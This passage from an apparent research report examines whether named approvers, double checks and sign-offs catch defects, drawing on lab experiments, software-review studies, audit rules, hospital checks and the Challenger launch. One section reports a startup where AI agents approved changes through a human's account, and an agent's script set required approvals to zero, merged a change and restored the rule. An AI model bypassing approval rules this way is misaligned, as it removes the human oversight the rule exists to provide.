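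Real groups also do better than the theory predicts. In a laboratory experiment reported in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017), individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as expected. But the larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer, contrary to the theory. Goeree and colleagues could explain this by allowing for some randomness in people's choices. They also found that some people volunteered much more readily than others.

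Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, looked for people who want to be the one who helps. Everyone in a group of two to eight received $10 except one member, and any of the others could volunteer to give up $1 or $4 to help. Only the first volunteer had to pay. Depending on the conditions, between 15% and 36% of people volunteered at the first possible moment, which makes sense only if they preferred helping to letting somebody else do it. The share was highest when helping cost $1 and the researchers announced who had paid. When helping cost $4, the announcement raised the share only from 15% to 19%, which could easily be chance. A few eager people are enough when only one has to act, but reading test reports probably attracts fewer of them, since the reader usually finds nothing and gets no thanks.

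Meta tested the effect of assigning code reviews to a named person. Its programmers often sent a code change to a whole team for review, and the company suspected that each member was leaving it to the others. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which the review system picked one of the three most suitable reviewers at random and assigned the change to that person. The study covered 12,500 programmers who submitted changes, half of whom kept the old arrangement. Naming a reviewer cut the time that changes spent in review by 11.6%, with no significant change in how long reviewers looked at each one. One developer worried that the assigned reviews would crowd out others, but Meta found no sign of that.

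This is strong evidence that naming somebody gets a review done sooner. It doesn't show that the reviews got better, because Rigby and colleagues did not measure how many defects the reviewers found.

### From bystanders to control rooms

The idea of diffusion of responsibility goes back to an experiment that the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané published in 1968. Students talking over an intercom heard another student apparently having a seizure. Of those who believed that nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed that four others were listening. If five people had been listening, each with an independent 31% chance of going for help, the chance that at least one would have done so is 84%, almost the same as with a single bystander.

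In social loafing, people still act, but they try less hard in a group than alone. They pull less hard on a rope and clap more quietly. It affects mental work too. Skitka describes research from 1989 in which people in groups of three thought of 75% as many uses for an object as they did alone. The groups also made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes.

Cymek and colleagues looked for social loafing in a simulated chemical plant. Thirty-six participants spent 48 minutes ordering chemicals, exchanging coolant and monitoring an automated system that controlled the reaction chambers. They had to open two readings to check any one of the system's 144 decisions fully. Half of the participants worked alone. The others believed that they shared the monitoring with a partner sitting next to them, and that the researchers would evaluate only the pair's joint performance.

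People working alone fully checked 112 decisions on average, while each person in a pair checked 85. Together, the two members of a pair covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone. Two people checking independently at the solo rate would have covered about 137. Paired participants checked slightly less over time, while solo participants checked slightly more. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how motivated or liable they said they felt, so asking approvers whether they take their duty seriously may reveal little.

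The automated system never failed in that experiment, so the study measured people's checking but not whether they caught errors. Cymek's later *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) included failures. People who worked in pairs and expected to be evaluated only as a pair each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair as a whole did no better than one person.

If two people checking the same work each find a quarter fewer failures than they would alone, the second person's benefit can disappear, depending on how good each is alone. Two people who would each find 90% of failures alone will find 89% together, while two who would each find half will find 61%. A second checker therefore helps most where a single checker is poor, provided that the evidence is there to find.

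In another experiment with the flight simulation and its imperfect automated aid, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 two-person crews. On average, the individuals and crews missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Having a second person made no significant difference to either number. The co-pilots also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Nobody measured how closely the co-pilots were watching, so we can't tell from the study whether they were loafing or busy.

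Skitka also tried telling people that they must verify the aid's instructions, and adding the word "Verify" to each instruction. Neither had a significant effect. Explaining beforehand what kinds of mistakes people make with such aids reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but they missed just as many events that the aid did not announce.

McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, reviewed nine studies from outside healthcare, where double checks of medicines have a separate literature. None of the nine found that two people detected errors better than one, although small studies can easily miss a real advantage.

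### Checking after somebody else

Release approvals often happen in sequence, and the later approver usually knows what the earlier one decided. Cymek's 2024 study compared visible checks, in which the second person sees the first person's findings, with blinded checks, in which they don't. Participants searched for the letter E in noisy images that resembled mammograms, using the mouse to sharpen one small area at a time. Only 32 of 320 images contained an E. Some participants worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team of two.

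Cymek found no sign of social loafing when checks were blinded. People working alone found 40% of the targets. The combined results of first and second inspectors included 71%, slightly more than the 65% the redundancy formula predicts.

In the visible version, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. Cymek had placed them, all correctly. The marks stopped for the last quarter of the images, as if the partner had become tired, which left nine targets for the second inspector to find.

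| Inspector | Seconds per image | Targets found in the last quarter, out of 9 | False alarms in the whole session |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | 7.62 | 3.21 | 1.58 |
| First of two | 8.89 | 4.00 | 3.84 |
| Second of two | 7.02 | 3.05 | 0.42 |
| Team | 16.04 | 6.06 | 4.28 |

Second inspectors searched for significantly less time than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone, so this was not clearly social loafing. Part of the gap may have arisen because first inspectors tried harder when they knew somebody would see their marks. They searched longer than solo inspectors, but that difference narrowly missed significance.

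The teams still found almost twice as many targets as one person did, but they also raised more false alarms. In the last quarter, teams found 70% of the targets with blinded checks and 67% with visible ones, so blinding made little difference to the final result. However, each group had only about 20 people, and the teams existed only in the data, so no second inspector had to deal with a real partner's mistakes.

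These results favor double checking much more than the control room results do. One reason may be that solo inspectors found so little that a second person had plenty to add. The inspectors also had no other tasks. Cymek describes an earlier pair of experiments, published with Dietrich Manzey in 2022, in which people checked chemicals while doing two other tasks. With blinded checks, there was again no loafing. When second checkers could see the ratings of a nearly perfect partner, they checked substantially less and didn't put the saved effort into their other tasks. The teams still found more defects than people working alone. An approver with other duties and a deadline is probably more like these participants than like the ones who only searched images.

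A partner's track record seems to matter more than their reputation. *Redundant systems influences on performance* (1997) tested people who checked documents for errors. Cymek reports that people who checked after a highly reliable checker spent less time and missed more errors, but people who checked after a less reliable one did not. In another experiment, people looked for cracks in copper parts after a colleague whom the researchers had described as highly experienced. The colleague had found only 66% of the flaws, and the participants searched as successfully as others who had not heard that description. If this pattern is general, approvers will be least careful when they check after the stages that have worked best so far.

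Seeing a colleague's findings can also help. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which 85 programmers and students reviewed code, some of them with earlier reviewers' comments in view. The comments helped them find particular kinds of bugs that they would otherwise have overlooked. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) cites the same research as evidence that comments can bias reviewers towards whatever problem is already on their minds. Even so, a comment such as "the rounding looks wrong here" is more useful to the next reviewer than a green tick, which doesn't show them where to look and gives them a reason to stop checking.

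Some direct evidence supports keeping checkers apart. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people work in pairs to spot trains on the wrong route. They were more accurate when they checked independently than when they checked together. Cymek also cites a Dutch study of breast screening in which blinded second readings found marginally more cancers but produced slightly more false alarms.

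### Checking after a machine

At most approval gates, automated tests check the work before the human approver does. In the closest experiment, *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), 42 students inspected images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Half worked alone, and the others received boards on which a robot had supposedly already marked the defects. The robot was right about everything for the first three quarters of the session and then missed five defects.

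People working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups searched equally large areas of the boards for about the same time, and both said they had made an effort and felt responsible. The researchers suggest that people working after the robot kept moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. The evidence is moderate because the difference is significant only in a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that the robot could not improve people's performance.

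If the explanation is right, a company can't detect this kind of loafing by logging how long approvers keep the test report open. Meta's experiment would also be less reassuring, because unchanged viewing time was its main evidence that reviewers weren't rushing. Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues, in *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, call it "algorithmic loafing" when people follow a machine's recommendations without analysing them.

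### Four stages that all see a pass

Suppose a release pipeline has four stages: a developer checks a new model, automated tests evaluate it, a safety reviewer signs off, and a manager gives final approval. Everyone after the developer can see that the previous stage passed. 100 defective models enter the pipeline, and each stage, working independently and with full effort, would catch half of the defects that reach it.

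| What happens | Defective models released |
| --- | --- |
| All four stages work independently and with full effort | 6 |
| The reviewer and the manager relax and each catch only a quarter | 14 |
| The reviewer and the manager see only the test report, which shows nothing wrong | 25 |
| The developer also relaxes and catches only 30% | 35 |

In the third case, the reviewer and the manager both sign off but catch nothing. In the fourth, a four-stage pipeline does worse than a conscientious developer and a good set of tests would do without approvers.

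The developer's lapse is the most speculative part of the example. The experiments give reasonable evidence that people relax when they check after a reliable colleague or machine, especially when they are busy, but weaker evidence that people relax when someone else will check after them. First inspectors in Cymek's study worked at least as hard as people working alone, and in one of the experiments with copper parts, inspectors who expected a second inspection found as many flaws as those who didn't.

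The manager may also mistake three passes for three independent pieces of evidence. Suppose 2% of models are defective, each stage would catch half of the defects, and good models always pass. If the three earlier checks were independent, about 1 in 390 of the models that reach the manager would be defective. If the tests and the reviewer only repeated the developer's conclusion, it would be about 1 in 100. The manager sees the same three ticks in both cases, and might reasonably decide that a close look isn't worth the time. If the model then fails, the people responsible for each of the four stages can point to the other three, which is the problem of many hands again.

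### Arrangements that keep people checking

The best-supported remedy is to make each person's contribution identifiable. In Cymek's 2018 study, people in pairs who expected feedback on their own performance after the experiment checked about as much and found about as many failures as people working alone, and their pairs outperformed single people. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* also found that expecting individual feedback reduced loafing. In the 1997 document-checking study, accountability increased accuracy and the time people spent.

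Participants in these experiments expected to be told what they had checked and what they had missed, but a release log records neither, although it identifies who signed. A company can give this feedback only if it knows which defects were there to find, as it would if it had planted them. Airports already insert fake threats into X-ray images of luggage. This also makes targets less rare, which helps because people miss a larger share of targets that they seldom see.

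Independent checks have moderate support. The rail experiment's results favoured them, and Cymek found no loafing in blinded checks, whether or not people had other tasks. In the 2024 study, however, team results were nearly the same when the checks were visible. A company could hide the reviewer's verdict from the manager until the manager has recorded their own. This would do little good if both relied on the same test report, so the manager would also need some separate evidence, such as a few dozen of the model's answers chosen at random.

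Only indirect evidence supports giving each stage its own question. Cymek cites research from 1982 showing that people loaf more when their contribution duplicates somebody else's. The developer could state which cases the tests leave out, the safety reviewer could state the worst thing the model might do, and the manager could state whether the company could withdraw it within an hour. Nobody could then assume that a colleague had dealt with their question. But the company would lose the redundancy it wanted, because only one person would answer each question. It would make sense to require a second, independent answer only where a mistake would be very serious, and to remove signatures that have no question attached.

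## Field studies of approval and signature requirements

Hospitals, audit firms and software companies have required approvals and signatures for decades, so researchers can study whether the work improved. Field studies include the habits, deadlines and career worries that short laboratory sessions leave out. Their main weakness is that hardly anybody assigns signature rules at random. A company usually adds an approval because something went wrong or because a regulator insisted, and either could affect failures even without the approval.

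### Approval boards

Many large companies send important software changes to a change advisory board, a committee from outside the development team. The best-known evidence against these boards comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research group that joined Google Cloud in 2018. In *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim analysed DORA's survey data from 2014 to 2017, according to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*. Approval by an outside body was associated with slower delivery and slower recovery from failures. It had "no correlation with change fail rate" (the share of releases that need an urgent fix), as quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*.

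DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* (2019) came to a similar conclusion. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be "low performers" if significant changes needed approval from a board or a senior manager. DORA again found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group, so confusion about the process may be part of the problem.

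DORA has no list of everybody who works in software, so it promoted the survey through email lists and social media and asked people to pass it on, a method called snowball sampling. Respondents reported how often their teams released, how long changes took to reach users, how quickly the teams recovered from failures and what share of changes failed. DORA used these answers to sort the respondents into four performance groups, and used a correlation-based model to find which practices went with better performance.

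A survey that asks each person once can't show whether the board or the poor performance came first. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* warns that companies often respond to unstable software by adding approvals, as Amazon reportedly did. In that case, companies with boards would look worse even if the boards were useful. Another problem with the figure of 2.6 is that performance is defined partly by speed. A board that meets every two weeks slows a team down, which pushes it towards the bottom group whatever its failure rate.

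The lack of any reduction in failures is harder to dismiss. DORA also found support for the hypothesis that approvals slow a team down, so that it releases larger batches less often and more of its changes fail. If approvals add failures in this way but show no overall correlation with them, boards may be catching some bad changes while the larger releases offset the benefit. DORA doesn't draw that conclusion, and self-reported failure rates are too rough to settle it. Still, a company that wants to keep a board should probably ensure that it doesn't delay small changes.

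Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined the technology changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, 1.6% of all changes and 3.8% of major changes caused an incident. HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that some boards rejected none that year. The FCA suggested that the boards might be doing "flight control" rather than assurance, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*.

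A high approval rate does not necessarily mean that a board reviews changes carelessly. If about 4% of major changes are bad, a perfect board would approve about 96%. Teams may also fix or withdraw weak proposals before the meeting because they expect questions. A board that rejects nothing in a year is harder to defend, although it might have asked for revisions that nobody recorded as rejections.

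The FCA's findings don't support abolishing oversight. According to Regulation Tomorrow, firms with longer-established governance arrangements tended to have more successful changes. Forrester's *The New Change Management* similarly reports that effective change management was associated with better availability, but sending every change to a board was not. Both findings are also correlations. Boards most likely add so little because, as DORA suggests, people far removed from a change may not understand what it will do.

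### Colleagues reviewing code

DORA recommends that a teammate approve each change during code review, with support from automated tests. The reviewer can then read the change and talk to the person who wrote it.

For *Accountability in Code Review*, Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025) interviewed 16 software engineers about why they feel answerable for the quality of their code. The engineers cited personal standards, professional integrity, pride in their code and concern for their reputation. Only the last depends on other people finding out about a mistake. The researchers then held focus groups with 23 engineers to compare review by colleagues with review by a language model. When colleagues did the review, code authors and reviewers felt answerable to each other. This mutual accountability was lost when a language model did the review, because nobody can be accountable to a model.

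*Engagement in Code Review* (2025) also found that accountability in peer review worked like a social contract within the team. When engineers used a language model, they felt accountable only to their own professional standards. Some engineers have high standards and will check the model's comments carefully. But a company that replaces colleagues with a model loses any extra care that engineers took because they expected colleagues to question them.

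These small studies rely on what engineers report about themselves, and they don't show that accountable reviewers find more defects. Their findings are consistent with the accountability experiments, in which people thought harder when they expected to talk with someone whose views they didn't know, and with Bovens's definition, which requires someone who can ask questions. When an approver works in another department and never speaks to the developers, the company has a named approver but little of this conversation or questioning.

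### Reviewing what an AI agent wrote

AI agents have greatly increased the amount of code that people must approve. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on nearly 5,000 survey responses, found that greater use of AI was associated with faster delivery but also with more failed releases and unplanned fixes. About 30% of respondents had little or no trust in AI-generated code. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) calls the time spent checking AI-generated code the "verification tax" and argues that testing and change approval must scale up to handle the volume. It is a guide to estimating financial returns and doesn't measure whether approvals of AI-written code prevent failures.

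Other data suggest that reviewers are struggling. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, cites data on 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros showing that, by May 2026, review time and incidents per change had grown several times faster than individual output. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Most thought agents reduced their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding.

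People who read code carefully may still be careless about other approvals. Coding agents often ask permission to run a command or open a file, and these actions can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than the others. Perhaps heavy users both see more incidents and grow tired of the prompts, but the result is some evidence against the idea that awareness of the danger makes people check.

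In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers become less careful with practice. They used seven months of data from 2025 to follow 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). Reviewers approved in 30.1% of their earlier reviews and 36.8% of their later ones. They left 22% fewer comments on the code in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so general leniency doesn't explain the result.

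Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, partly because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. But better code could also lead to fewer comments, since many comments point out problems. The agents received updates during 2025, and nobody measured the quality of their code, so reviewers may have been right to approve more of it. The typical delay before a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which probably reflects longer queues rather than slower reading.

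Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found what looks like the opposite trend. In mid-2025, more than half of the AI-written changes that open-source projects accepted went in without human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written changes. Both trends could be real if more changes now get a review but each review is lighter.

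A developer who asks an agent for code and then approves it could be counted as an independent reviewer of the agent's work or as an author approving their own. Agarwal and colleagues found that this choice determines whether AI-written changes appear to get more or less independent review than human-written ones. A company that reports "100% human review" should therefore explain who it counts as a reviewer.

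Many reviews also involve other AI tools. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared reviewed changes within the same projects.

| Who left the recorded review | AI-written changes | Human-written changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI agents only | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| People and AI agents | 34.3% | 21.9% |
| People only | 8.1% | 25.2% |

About a quarter of the human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% of those on human-written changes. The people who gave these instructions were partly directing the work they were reviewing. Some maintainers read code without commenting, so the table may understate how often people read the changes.

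Automated review doesn't seem to settle whether a change is acceptable. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) covers 3,109 pull requests. Projects accepted 45% of the changes that only AI tools had reviewed and 68% of those that only people had reviewed. People may prefer to review promising changes, so the gap doesn't prove that human review improved the changes.

Measurements of time are similarly mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects accepted AI-written changes faster in every quarter, although the overall difference was negligible. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, which found that people needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. Neither figure measures how long anybody spent reading, and a change can wait all day before someone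 looks at it for ten seconds.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment whose title summarises its result, came closer to measuring attention. In it, 32 software practitioners reviewed four short programs, each for up to ten minutes, with some of the code labelled as AI-generated. People can evidently give AI-labelled code proper attention when they have only four programs to review and know their eyes are being tracked, but an approver with forty releases due by noon has far more to review and no eye tracker.

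### Approvals submitted by an agent

At one startup, the records could not show whether a person had made the decision to approve a change. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) studied twelve weeks of work at Bashi AI, a London company with three engineers, where Manji is the technical lead. The company was preparing for a security audit and required every change to its main code to pass a test and be approved from an account other than the author's.

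From 3 October 2026, all 263 changes covered by the study met this rule. But 71 of them, or 27%, met it only because of an approval that an AI agent had submitted through Manji's account. The agent reviewed a colleague's change, confirmed that the tests had passed and clicked approve. In many cases another agent had helped write the change. GitHub recorded a normal approval by the technical lead.

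Manji had made some of the decisions in those 71 cases and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which was which. The signature therefore doesn't show who made the decision, the one function that even sceptics usually grant it. The case differs from a typical moral crumple zone because Manji set up the arrangement and could have changed it. An employee whose manager told them to lend their account to an agent would be in a much worse position.

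The agents could also turn off the rule, and an approver can't be much of a safeguard against a system that can remove the need for approval. A few days before the rule became consistently binding, a script run by an agent set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a change and restored the setting ten seconds later. During an emergency security repair, agents repeatedly switched off enforcement for individual merges.

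The other two engineers described what their approvals meant. One usually read "a good part of the diff, but not every line" (the diff is the list of changed lines). Review agents read the code, ran the tests and drafted the comments, and the engineer checked their findings and decided whether to approve. This engineer approved two changes "with one precondition", but the platform recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the precondition being met.

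Both engineers thought review was useful when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or extreme values. One reran a test that had passed in the pipeline, and it failed three times out of five. Two people at one company are limited evidence, but their answers fit the earlier point that extra effort helps only when there is something new to find. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, reserving approval credentials for people, and stating what a person's approval means.

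### Auditors who sign their own names

None of the software studies isolates the effect of adding a name, but changes in auditing rules come close. When an audit firm checks a company's accounts, one of the firm's partners leads the work. In some countries, the audit report used to carry only the firm's name. Regulators then began requiring the partner's name as well, which let researchers compare audits before and after the change.

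Britain required audit partners to sign audit reports in their own names for financial years starting from April 2008. In *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (2013), Joseph Carcello and Chan Li found several signs of better audits afterwards. Companies had smaller abnormal accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on accounting judgements and that a statistical model can't explain. Fewer companies only just reached an earnings target, which can indicate that managers have manipulated the figures. Auditors also issued more qualified opinions, which express a reservation about the accounts. Audit fees rose too.

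The new rule arrived during the financial crisis. In 2009, auditors had good reasons to become more cautious whether or not they signed, and companies had fewer profits to manipulate. Carcello and Li tried to allow for this by comparing the results with those of companies abroad, but the crisis didn't affect every country in the same way.

The Netherlands had introduced a similar rule a few years earlier, before the crisis. Blay, Notbohm, Schelleman and Valencia (2014), in *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, found no clear improvement in audit quality there.

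For audit reports issued since 31 January 2017, firms in the United States have had to name the partner in a public database, but the partner doesn't have to sign the report personally. In *What's in a Name?*, Cunningham, Li, Stein and Wright (2019) found little convincing evidence that the rule had changed audit quality or fees soon after it took effect. They used difference-in-differences analyses, which compared changes in audits covered by the rule with changes over the same period in audits that weren't.

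| Country | What changed | Audit quality | Fees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | Partner signs the report | Improved on several measures | Rose |
| Netherlands | Partner signs the report | No clear improvement | Not a main result |
| United States | Firm discloses the partner's name | Little evidence of change | Little evidence of change |

One possible explanation is that signing affects people more than having their name entered in a database, which would fit the British and American results but not the Dutch one. Another is that naming partners helps only where they didn't already feel accountable. American partners already faced lawsuits and inspections, and their firms and clients knew who they were. The rule disclosed their names to investors, who seldom deal with them directly. The pilots in Mosier's experiment, who also showed no benefit from added accountability, may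 have already felt accountable too.

The studies also had to measure audit quality indirectly. Abnormal accruals come from the client's accounts, which depend on its managers and its business as well as on the auditor. Small improvements could easily go undetected in such a noisy measure, and the effects of a recession could be mistaken for an improvement. The British result is therefore encouraging but too weak to outweigh the other two.

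Even if the improvement in British audits was real, it might not carry over to releases. A worried audit partner can order more tests, and the client may pay for them. The rise in fees could reflect this extra work, or just a charge for the partner's extra personal risk. A release approver who asks for two more days of testing usually meets objections about the delivery date. To copy the British rule properly, a company would have to give approvers a budget as well as require their signatures.

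### Double checks of medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Observers recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who didn't know how each dose had been checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

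Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses checked only 36 of these (1%) independently. For 92.5%, they did what the researchers called a primed check, in which one nurse shares information that could influence the other, such as what the dose should be. The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check or none.

Where the policy required double checks, doses that got one had 11% lower odds of an error than doses that didn't. The confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so this could easily be chance. Almost none of the checks were independent, so the result provides very little evidence about independent checks. It does suggest that the usual kind of required check adds little. Each one took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per thousand doses.

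Nurses also chose to double-check about a quarter of the doses for which the policy didn't require it. Those doses had 29% lower odds of an error (confidence interval 5% to 46% lower). Perhaps nurses ask for a check when they notice something odd, and a colleague who knows about the worry looks harder. Careful nurses may also ask more often, in which case the check itself might not explain the lower odds. Either way, nurses who ask for a check have a reason to, which may not be true when they repeat a required check many times a day.

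An earlier systematic review by Koyama and colleagues (2020), *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One found that double checking reduced errors, another found no association, and the third measured only how often staff followed the rule. None of the 13 measured whether double checking reduced harm to patients. The evidence is too weak to show that double checking fails, but hospitals require it with much more confidence than the research supports.

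A release approver who sees that the tests have passed and two colleagues have approved is doing a primed check. In laboratory studies, teams whose members could see each other's findings often found more defects than one person did, so a primed second check can still be useful. But the hospital study shows that checks rarely stay independent in practice, even when independence is their purpose.

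### The Qualified Person

Medicine manufacturing probably has the clearest example of a named release approver. In the European Union, a manufacturer can't sell a batch until a Qualified Person certifies that it complies with the law and the terms of its authorisation. The law specifies the training and experience this person must have. The Qualified Person can't repeat every test, and the rules allow them to rely on other people's work within a proper quality system.

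No good study seems to show whether requiring a legally named person to sign for each batch makes medicines safer. The EU has required this since the 1970s, alongside factory inspections, batch testing and detailed records, so it is very hard to separate the signature's effect from theirs. Comparing the EU with the United States, where the rules give a quality control unit the power to release or reject a batch instead, is also difficult because the two systems differ in their inspections, products and recall rules. A higher number of recalls may reflect worse factories or just a more thorough search for defects.

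The Qualified Person is therefore a useful model for designing the approver's job, but it is not evidence that naming somebody works, because the job also comes with training, access to the records and the legal power to hold back a batch. Nobody has measured the separate effect of the certificate, so a software company that copied only the certificate would not know what effect to expect.

### What the signer can inspect

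These signers all approve work done mostly by other people, usually under pressure not to delay it. They differ greatly in what they can find out before they sign.

| Signer | What they can inspect | How they can find out more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audit partner | Accounts, contracts and the team's working papers | Order more tests or question the client |
| Second nurse | The medicine, its label and the prescription | Repeat the calculation or call the doctor |
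| Qualified Person | Batch records and test results | Investigate a deviation or hold the batch |
| Code reviewer | The changed lines and the tests | Run the code or question the author |
| Release approver | Whatever the pipeline displays | Often, only ask somebody else |

A second nurse can check a dose by comparing the syringe with the prescription. An approver has no comparable correct answer for a large software change or a new AI model. They can confirm that a model scored 92 on an evaluation, but the score doesn't show which questions users will ask. If required double checks show no clear benefit when both nurses can see the syringe, we should expect less from an approver who has no equivalent to check.

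A medicine batch is also much more uniform than a model's behaviour. If a factory mixes the ingredients properly, a sample of tablets is good evidence about the rest. A few hundred of a model's answers are weaker evidence about its answers to different questions, even though the model hasn't changed.

A company can withdraw a software release after the canary stage, whereas a nurse can't take back an injection. The main sign-off could therefore come after that stage, except when a release risks harm that is serious from the first use, such as a leak of private data.

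Software companies could also run a much better study than any hospital or audit regulator has. Meta's experiment with assigned reviewers shows that large randomised trials are feasible. A company could release a random half of its low-risk changes after automated tests alone, require an approver for the other half, and compare the number of failures in each group.

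## Case reports of failed releases and who answered for them

Official inquiries into failures record what individual approvers knew on the day and what happened to them afterwards. Surveys and trials rarely do, because they compare many approvals at once. Some of the most thorough inquiries concern a rocket launch, a bank's computer system and a test car. Only the bank's case was an ordinary software release, but in all three an organisation relied on particular people to stop something that wasn't ready.

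### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, which the contractor Morton Thiokol had built. Two rubber O-rings should have sealed the joint, but they stiffened in the cold, and this was by far the coldest launch yet.

NASA's approval process resembled a release pipeline, but on paper. According to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, contractors first certified in writing that their parts were ready, and three levels of NASA management then held reviews in turn. Joseph Kilminster, the Thiokol vice president who ran the booster programme, signed his company's certificate on 9 January. Neither the certificate nor the several inches of paper from the later reviews mentioned any O-ring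 problem. Yet earlier flights had come back with damaged O-rings, and NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, had restricted launches because of the damage and then waived the restriction for six flights in a row. The top officials did not know about the restriction or the waivers.

Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026) explains that the space shuttles kept flying with a known fault because it hadn't yet caused a disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this the "normalization of deviance". An approver who sees the same harmless warning every week could easily develop the same habit.

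On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers heard that the temperature might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. They joined a telephone conference with NASA that evening. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C) or more, the lowest temperature on any previous flight. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch either. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, was appalled by the recommendation but said he would not launch against the contractor's advice, so Thiokol could have stopped the launch by holding to its position.

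Mulloy reportedly asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Kilminster asked for a five-minute break, which lasted half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch with sketches and photographs. Then Jerry Mason, the most senior executive in the room, told Lund to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Lund joined the other three executives in approving the launch.

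Lund told the commission that Thiokol normally had to prove its rocket was ready. That night, without noticing the change, the executives tried to prove that the rocket would fail, and they couldn't. NASA had asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, but he had no figure to give. The evidence was also less one-sided than it looks now, because a flight at 75°F (24°C) had shown O-ring damage too, though less of it.

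Hardy asked for the new recommendation in writing. According to The Salt Lake Tribune (2021), Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, declined to sign it, and his supervisor signed instead. Kilminster's name is on the fax. Mulloy testified that he didn't know of anyone asking McDonald to sign, and that such a request would have been unusual because Kilminster signed all such documents.

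McDonald's role that evening was a little more complicated than the popular story. Just before the break, he asked his colleagues to consider that the second O-ring might hold if the first leaked, which Hardy took as an argument for launching. But he then argued repeatedly for a delay, and told the NASA managers that if something went wrong, he wouldn't want to be the person explaining the decision to a board of inquiry.

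McDonald was thinking ahead to having to answer for the decision, as advocates of named approval hope approvers will. His refusal didn't stop the launch because Thiokol could get the required signature from someone else. The right to refuse protects nobody if the company can get the same approval from another person.

The signed fax then helped to hide the dispute, because Kilminster's signature didn't show whether the engineers agreed with him. At about five the next morning William Lucas, who ran NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, heard that some people at Thiokol had at first advised against launching. He didn't pass this on, and told the commission that it hadn't worried him enough to do so because he had seen a document signed by Kilminster. Four senior officials, including the launch director, had all the authority they needed to stop the launch, but testified that they had never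 heard of Thiokol's objections.

The engineers had one more chance to object at the end of the conference, when NASA asked whether anybody disagreed, but nobody spoke. Brian Russell, a Thiokol programme manager who had opposed the launch, told Michigan Public that he still regrets his silence.

The commission criticised organisations more than individuals. It concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position to please a major customer and that managers at Marshall tended to keep serious problems to themselves. Thiokol's $800 million contract was up for renewal, and the company faced a $10 million penalty if its boosters delayed a launch.

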